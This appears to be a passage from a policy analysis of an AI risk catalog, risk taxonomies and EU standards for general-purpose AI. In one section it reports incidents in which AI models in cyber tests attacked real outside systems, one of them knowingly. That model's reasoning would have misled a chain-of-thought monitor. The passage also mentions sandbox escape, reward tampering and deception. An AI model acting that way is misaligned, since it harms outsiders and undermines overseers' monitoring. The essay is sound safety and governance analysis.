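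Chin dropped the stage of emergence, expanded the scheme to seven dimensions and applied it to six catastrophic risks. New dimensions include whether one AI agent or several are involved, whether the harm reaches outsiders, and whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one. For example, mass unemployment would be a first-order effect of automation, and political instability in response would be a second-order one. Chin marks a dimension as "variable" where it is not specific to a risk, which is more realistic than always assigning one value. Some of the classifications are still doubtful. Chin describes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning mostly confined to those directly involved, although the victims of such an attack would mostly be bystanders.

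### A test case from 2026

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Two of the five dimensions, stage and entity, fit fairly well. The stage was pre-deployment, because Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a model. Only 13 percent of the risks in the MIT repository belong to that stage. The suggested measure for it is risk assessment, but here the assessment itself exposed outsiders to harm. The entity was a combination of people and AI, since people set the task and misconfigured the environment, and the models then worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run.

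Intent is harder to classify. The people involved did not mean to expose real systems, but the models' intent is less clear. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated. After further analysis, it concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had acted recklessly. One model recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. "Partially intentional" is the closest value, but it would not help a safety team decide what to fix.

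The incidents fit neither "isolated failure" nor "system failure". Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them, and it also thinks the models should have behaved appropriately without it. This wasn't an isolated failure, because two things went wrong and either one alone would have been harmless here. A system failure, in the taxonomy, comes from interactions rather than from the failure of a specific part, and here specific parts did fail.

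Technical attributes have a similar problem, because skill at hacking is a capability and misreading the evidence is an inadequacy, but the configuration error is neither. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a related gap in AI companies' safety frameworks, which focus on what models can do and tend to do, and give less systematic attention to how companies configure models and what they connect them to. Gipiškis is one of its 29 authors, though the paper says that not every author necessarily endorses all of it.

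A safety team could still use the dimensions as questions if it allowed more than one answer to each. For these incidents, the answers would lead to better isolation, closer supervision of long runs and training against recklessness. If the team had to choose a single answer, it might fix only one of the two faults.

### Levels of autonomy

Another appendix covers autonomous systems, which can perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision or correction. It adapts an earlier scheme that ranks systems by five properties. A system is transparent if its supervisor can observe how it gets from inputs to actions, and deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. An adaptable system learns while it operates. A cooperative system can change how it interacts with its environment with help from people or other AI systems, for example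 by adding a source of input. "Autopoietic" systems, which rank highest, modify their own structure or copy themselves without human help.

| Level | Transparent | Deterministic | Adaptable | Cooperative | Self-modifying or self-replicating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Deterministic | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 2. Non-transparent | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 3. Indeterministic | yes | no | no | no | no |
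| 4. Adaptable | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 5. Cooperative | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6. Autopoietic | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

According to the authors, systems at each level have all the risks of the levels below and some new ones. People can misuse even a non-transparent system at level 2. An adaptable system may tamper with its own reward, and a cooperative one may deceive or persuade people into taking unauthorized actions. The authors associate escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with level 6.

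Oddly, systems in the table become transparent again at level 3. An agent built on a large language model is typically neither transparent nor deterministic, so it matches none of the six levels. Making levels 3 to 6 non-transparent would solve this and fit better with the idea that risks accumulate. The link between escape and level 6 is also too strict, because a model can escape without copying or rewriting itself. As Anthropic notes, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

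Besides asking providers to discourage highly autonomous systems, the authors advised in 2024 against building any autonomous system on a GPAI model without first verifying that it had adequate supervision and control. The supervisor could be a person who influences most decisions or one who watches and can intervene. It could also be a weaker but reliable AI system, perhaps with occasional human review, or a program that follows fixed rules.

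By 2026, providers were selling AI agents. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, for example, has an automatic mode in which classifiers block dangerous actions. Providers have thus relied on supervising agents instead of withholding them, and the evidence that this supervision is adequate is mixed. The test models had run without the usual safeguards, so Anthropic checked afterwards what its safeguards would have done in the three main incidents. The classifiers from the automatic mode would have blocked two of them, and a separate set for cybersecurity would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the most serious one, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

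Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. The paper's condition is still sensible, but the paper lists kinds of supervision without explaining how to tell whether any is adequate.

### The catalog inside the MIT repository

The repository that the authors criticized has since added their catalog. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced version 4 in December 2025, and the initiative lists no later version. The catalog is document 62 of 74 in order of inclusion, which implies that version 3 added it in April 2025. Version 4 added Chin's paper as a separate document.

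Slattery and colleagues added the catalog's risk sources but kept their own two taxonomies. Their Causal Taxonomy still covers only entity, intent and timing, with no equivalent of failure dynamics. They do have a subdomain for risks from several interacting AI systems, including cascading failures like the Flash Crash. The catalog is one of the few documents (7 percent) that address it.

Gipiškis and colleagues would probably not mind the different arrangement, since they see no obvious best way to organize risk sources and consider a complete list more important than a well-organized one. The MIT team coded the catalog as covering 20 of the repository's 24 subdomains, more than any other document and compared with an average of 8. The four missing subdomains are unequal performance across groups, the loss of a shared sense of reality, the devaluation of human work and culture, and the welfare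 of AI systems. The count doesn't measure depth, since one entry is enough to cover a subdomain. It also doesn't account for risks that all 74 documents missed.

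## The catalog and the Code of Practice in European standards-making

Whether standards committees can use the catalog as its authors hoped depends on how European standards come about.

### How a European standard comes about

A harmonized standard begins with a request from the European Commission to the European standardization organizations. For AI, the standards are drafted by JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The national standards bodies that belong to CEN and CENELEC then comment and vote on the draft in a stage called the enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows. After publication the Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

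Only that reference gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can prove compliance some other way, but without the benefit of this presumption. Under the text of the Act in SpringLex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), the presumption is open to GPAI models as well as to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

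So far the work has concentrated on high-risk systems, the subject of the European Commission's request. The first standard it produced was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC presented in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard took legal effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

The standard closest to the catalog's subject, prEN 18228 on AI risk management, is still a draft. The project began in April 2024, according to the German standards body DIN (*AI Risk Management*). The European trade union confederation (ETUC) reports in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that JTC 21 finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope. The enquiry opened on May 7, 2026, about 15 months after the due date listed in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, which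 also lists a planned publication date of March 30, 2027.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on delayed AI standards if the enquiry goes well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. The drawback is that comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

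The draft standard prEN 18228 defines risk as the catalog does, but it calls a risk source a "hazard" and defines harm more narrowly. A slow loss of trust in public institutions would count as harm only if it damaged someone's health or interfered with fundamental rights. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but gives no acceptable levels, leaving open the step that Gipiškis and his coauthors considered the hardest.

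Gipiškis and his co-authors wrote the catalog mainly for standards on GPAI models, but there is no public sign that JTC 21 is drafting a harmonized standard for these models. They note that the catalog's entries can also apply to some narrower AI systems, so the committee could still use them. For GPAI models, the EU relies on the Code of Practice.

### Text made for copying

Gipiškis and colleagues placed all the catalog entries and their section on the safety-engineering loop in the public domain, so anyone may copy or change this text with or without credit. The rest of the paper, including the taxonomies, has a Creative Commons license that requires attribution. They also took care not to copy significant passages from their sources, so that no third party would hold copyright in an entry. This matters to standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, which reserve all rights in their standards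 and sell copies.

The entries are "descriptive without being prescriptive". They explain what a measure is, but not whether or when to use it, so committee members who disagree about making red teaming compulsory can still agree on what it is.

Unlike the catalog, a UC Berkeley team's risk management profile for GPAI recommends practices and controls for identifying, analyzing and reducing risks. The team, which describes the profile in Tech Policy Press, wants safety standards for GPAI to include criteria for unacceptable risk, and it wants governments to make them mandatory. A developer can act on the profile directly, but has to choose among the options in the catalog. A committee that copies the profile also adopts the Berkeley team's judgment of what is worth doing, whereas a committee that uses the catalog has to decide that itself.

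### From a description to a requirement

Under one of the catalog's measures, "Frequent testing when scaling model or dataset", developers test a model after significant increases in computing power, data or the number of parameters, because new abilities and faults can appear as a model grows. Early tests can keep a company from releasing the model too soon.

This text does not define a significant increase, so an auditor could not check a company against it. It also warns that even relatively small changes can introduce new properties, which suggests a lower threshold than "significant" does.

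Suppose that a committee settles on training compute, the total number of calculations in training, and drafts this rule: "The provider shall repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities each time training compute has grown by a factor of *k* since the last test." If compute grows from C₀ to C₁, the number of test rounds is

n = ⌊log(C₁ / C₀) / log k⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The table assumes that compute grows 100-fold, that each round takes two weeks, and that a dangerous ability appears at 20 times the starting compute.

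| Factor *k* | Test rounds, in multiples of C₀ | Total testing time | Ability found at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 12 weeks | 32 × C₀ |
| 4 | 4, 16, 64 | 6 weeks | 64 × C₀ |
| 10 | 10, 100 | 4 weeks | 100 × C₀ |

The company finds the ability only at the end of training if it uses a factor of 10, while a factor of 2 lets it find the ability much earlier but triples the testing time. The catalog doesn't help the company choose between them, because the choice depends on how much delay is acceptable and how bad a late discovery would be.

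Compute is also an incomplete trigger for tests, because a model can gain abilities from fine-tuning or new tools with little extra compute. The committee would have to decide whether those changes require tests too, and specify the tests and the records that an auditor can demand.

The standard would then need to specify which result stops a release. If it followed the approach of prEN 18228, each provider would set its own criteria, so two companies could follow the same standard, find the same ability in their models and make opposite decisions about release.

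### Two meanings of "state of the art"

The catalog's "Experimental" label is based on the definition of the state of the art in the Commission's standardization request, and prEN 18228 defines the term in nearly the same words.

The definition refers to "consolidated findings". This fits poorly with the authors' view that the definition covers knowledge of every listed risk source, because some entries have little support. For example, the catalog cites only one source for the risk that attackers exploit robustness certificates, and a provider could reasonably argue that one source is not a consolidated finding.

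There is still a case for holding risk sources to a lower standard than measures, because reading about a possible danger takes a company little effort, while adopting an unproven safeguard can cause new problems. But this is a reason why companies ought to know about the risk sources, and it doesn't follow from the definition.

The final Code uses the phrase differently, to mean the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology", as Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. Work at the forefront of research is often experimental, so a safeguard could be too immature for the Commission's request but still be expected under the Code. The catalog came out before the Code, so its authors could not have allowed for this, but a company that now reads "Experimental" as "optional" might be making a mistake.

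Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to decide which measures qualify. Eder and colleagues, including the catalog's co-author Chin, propose three criteria: the measure must be technically feasible, its burden must be proportionate to its effect, and outsiders must be able to check the evidence. Anyone could suggest a measure. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers, would then assess it with help from a scientific panel.

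The catalog's experimental measures include a safeguard for open models that is meant to survive attempts to remove it by fine-tuning. Whatever its label, under these criteria its supporters would need to show that developers can build it, that it is worth the cost, and that independent researchers get the same results when they attack it.

### Documented uptake

The documented uptake of the catalog is in other risk frameworks. Apart from the MIT repository, the main example is the database of mitigations by Saeri and colleagues, who used the catalog as a source and reproduced some of its pairs of risk sources and measures. They also used the third draft of the Code, but that is not evidence that either document influenced the other.

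There is no known public record of JTC 21, the Code's drafters or the AI Office using the catalog. Whether they used it is hard to settle because the license allows drafters to copy entries without naming the source.

JTC 21 is preparing a checklist for AI risk management, which Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists alongside prEN 18228. The catalog's material would suit the checklist, but that isn't evidence that JTC 21 has used it. Similar definitions wouldn't prove much either, since the catalog and the European drafts both borrow from ISO standards. Distinctive examples from the catalog, such as the chatbot that insists on restaurant meetings during a pandemic, would be better evidence because they would be unlikely to appear in the finished checklist by coincidence.

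### What the 2025 comparison measured

Gipiškis also worked on the Code more directly, as a co-author of the comparison with company practices. For each measure in the safety and security part of the third draft (Commitments II.1 to II.16), Stelling and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for relevant passages. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The documents included frontier safety frameworks, in which companies explain how they intend to handle dangerous capabilities, and model cards, which describe a particular model and its tests. The published abstract lists eight authors without affiliations, so it does not make clear what role, if any, outside organizations such as the nonprofit SaferAI had in the work.

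For most of the measures, Stelling and colleagues found relevant quotes from at least five companies. If a company calls a measure unrealistic, a regulator can therefore point to competitors that have already written something similar. Stelling and colleagues do not present the result as a sign of legal compliance or take a position on whether the Code or the companies' policies are good.

Those are separate questions, as a hypothetical measure shows. Suppose a code requires companies to repeat their safety tests after every major update, and researchers find relevant quotes from six of twelve companies. The measure has a precedent at half of them. But perhaps three of the six promise tests only "where appropriate", two describe a single past test, and one promises a test after every major update. Only the last company's published policy matches the measure, and the company complies only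 if it keeps its promise. The six companies without quotes may be running the tests without writing about them.

All twelve companies could comply and still miss most dangerous changes if the tests detect, for example, only one in ten.

The threshold also requires only five of the 13 companies (38 percent), so a measure could reach it even if the other eight had published nothing about it.

### The final Code and its enforcement

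The comparison's abstract is dated July 11, 2025, the month the EU published the final Code. By then the drafters had reduced the 16 safety and security commitments to ten. Outside assessors and whistleblower protection, which had their own commitments in the third draft, became parts of broader ones. The comparison's counts therefore do not apply directly to the final text.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the measures in the final version of the Code with the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. One measure commits companies to base decisions about developing and releasing a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable.

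The final Code still needs interpretation. Measure 8.1, for example, requires providers to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code came out, the EU published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a DG CNECT report on what this commitment means in practice. It combines a legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries and adds a detailed checklist for providers. A committee would have to do much the same work to turn a catalog entry into a rule.

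Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show compliance another way.

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties for GPAI providers took effect, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, though this does not establish that either company broke the law. Uuk also reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, which suggests that the groups did not take it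 for granted.

### The dispute over standards for frontier AI

CEN and CENELEC argue that harmonized standards create legal certainty and turn regulation into something engineers can use. The Berkeley team's case for standards is more about safety, since it wants binding limits on what developers may release. These goals can conflict, because a standard that only prescribes a process gives companies certainty without limiting what they may release.

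Opponents of detailed rules can point to how fast AI changes. According to interface, rules that are too specific become obsolete before they apply, while rules that are too vague leave companies guessing. The timetable of prEN 18228 supports the concern about obsolescence. If the standard appears on schedule, it will have taken almost three years, during which developers have released several generations of models. Referring to the "state of the art" avoids fixing a method that will soon be out of date, but someone then has to keep deciding what the phrase covers.

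There are also technical difficulties. In a white paper, Galisai (2026) lists randomness in AI behavior, dependence on data, immature evaluation methods, and changes over a system's life. Galisai nonetheless considers standards workable if general ones define the process and the evidence, and sector-specific ones set the thresholds. This seems well suited to a medical scanner but is harder to apply to a GPAI model. The same model may give medical advice, write software and answer legal questions, so no single sector's committee could set its limits.

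Another dispute is over who writes the standards. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness from the organizations that draft the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The catalog has an advantage here because anyone can read it for free and see which sources each entry relies on.

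In the United States, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to a press report summarized in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They are modeling it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing AI models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The labs first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

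Some in the industry disagree. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Bill Gates objects because he considers self-regulation insufficient for AI.

The labs know their models better than any outside committee does and could probably write usable tests faster than JTC 21. But they would be setting the conditions for their own product launches, a conflict of interest similar to the one the catalog describes for auditors too close to a developer. Certified outside auditors would help only if the authority could act on their findings, and the labs have not yet said what enforcement powers it would have.
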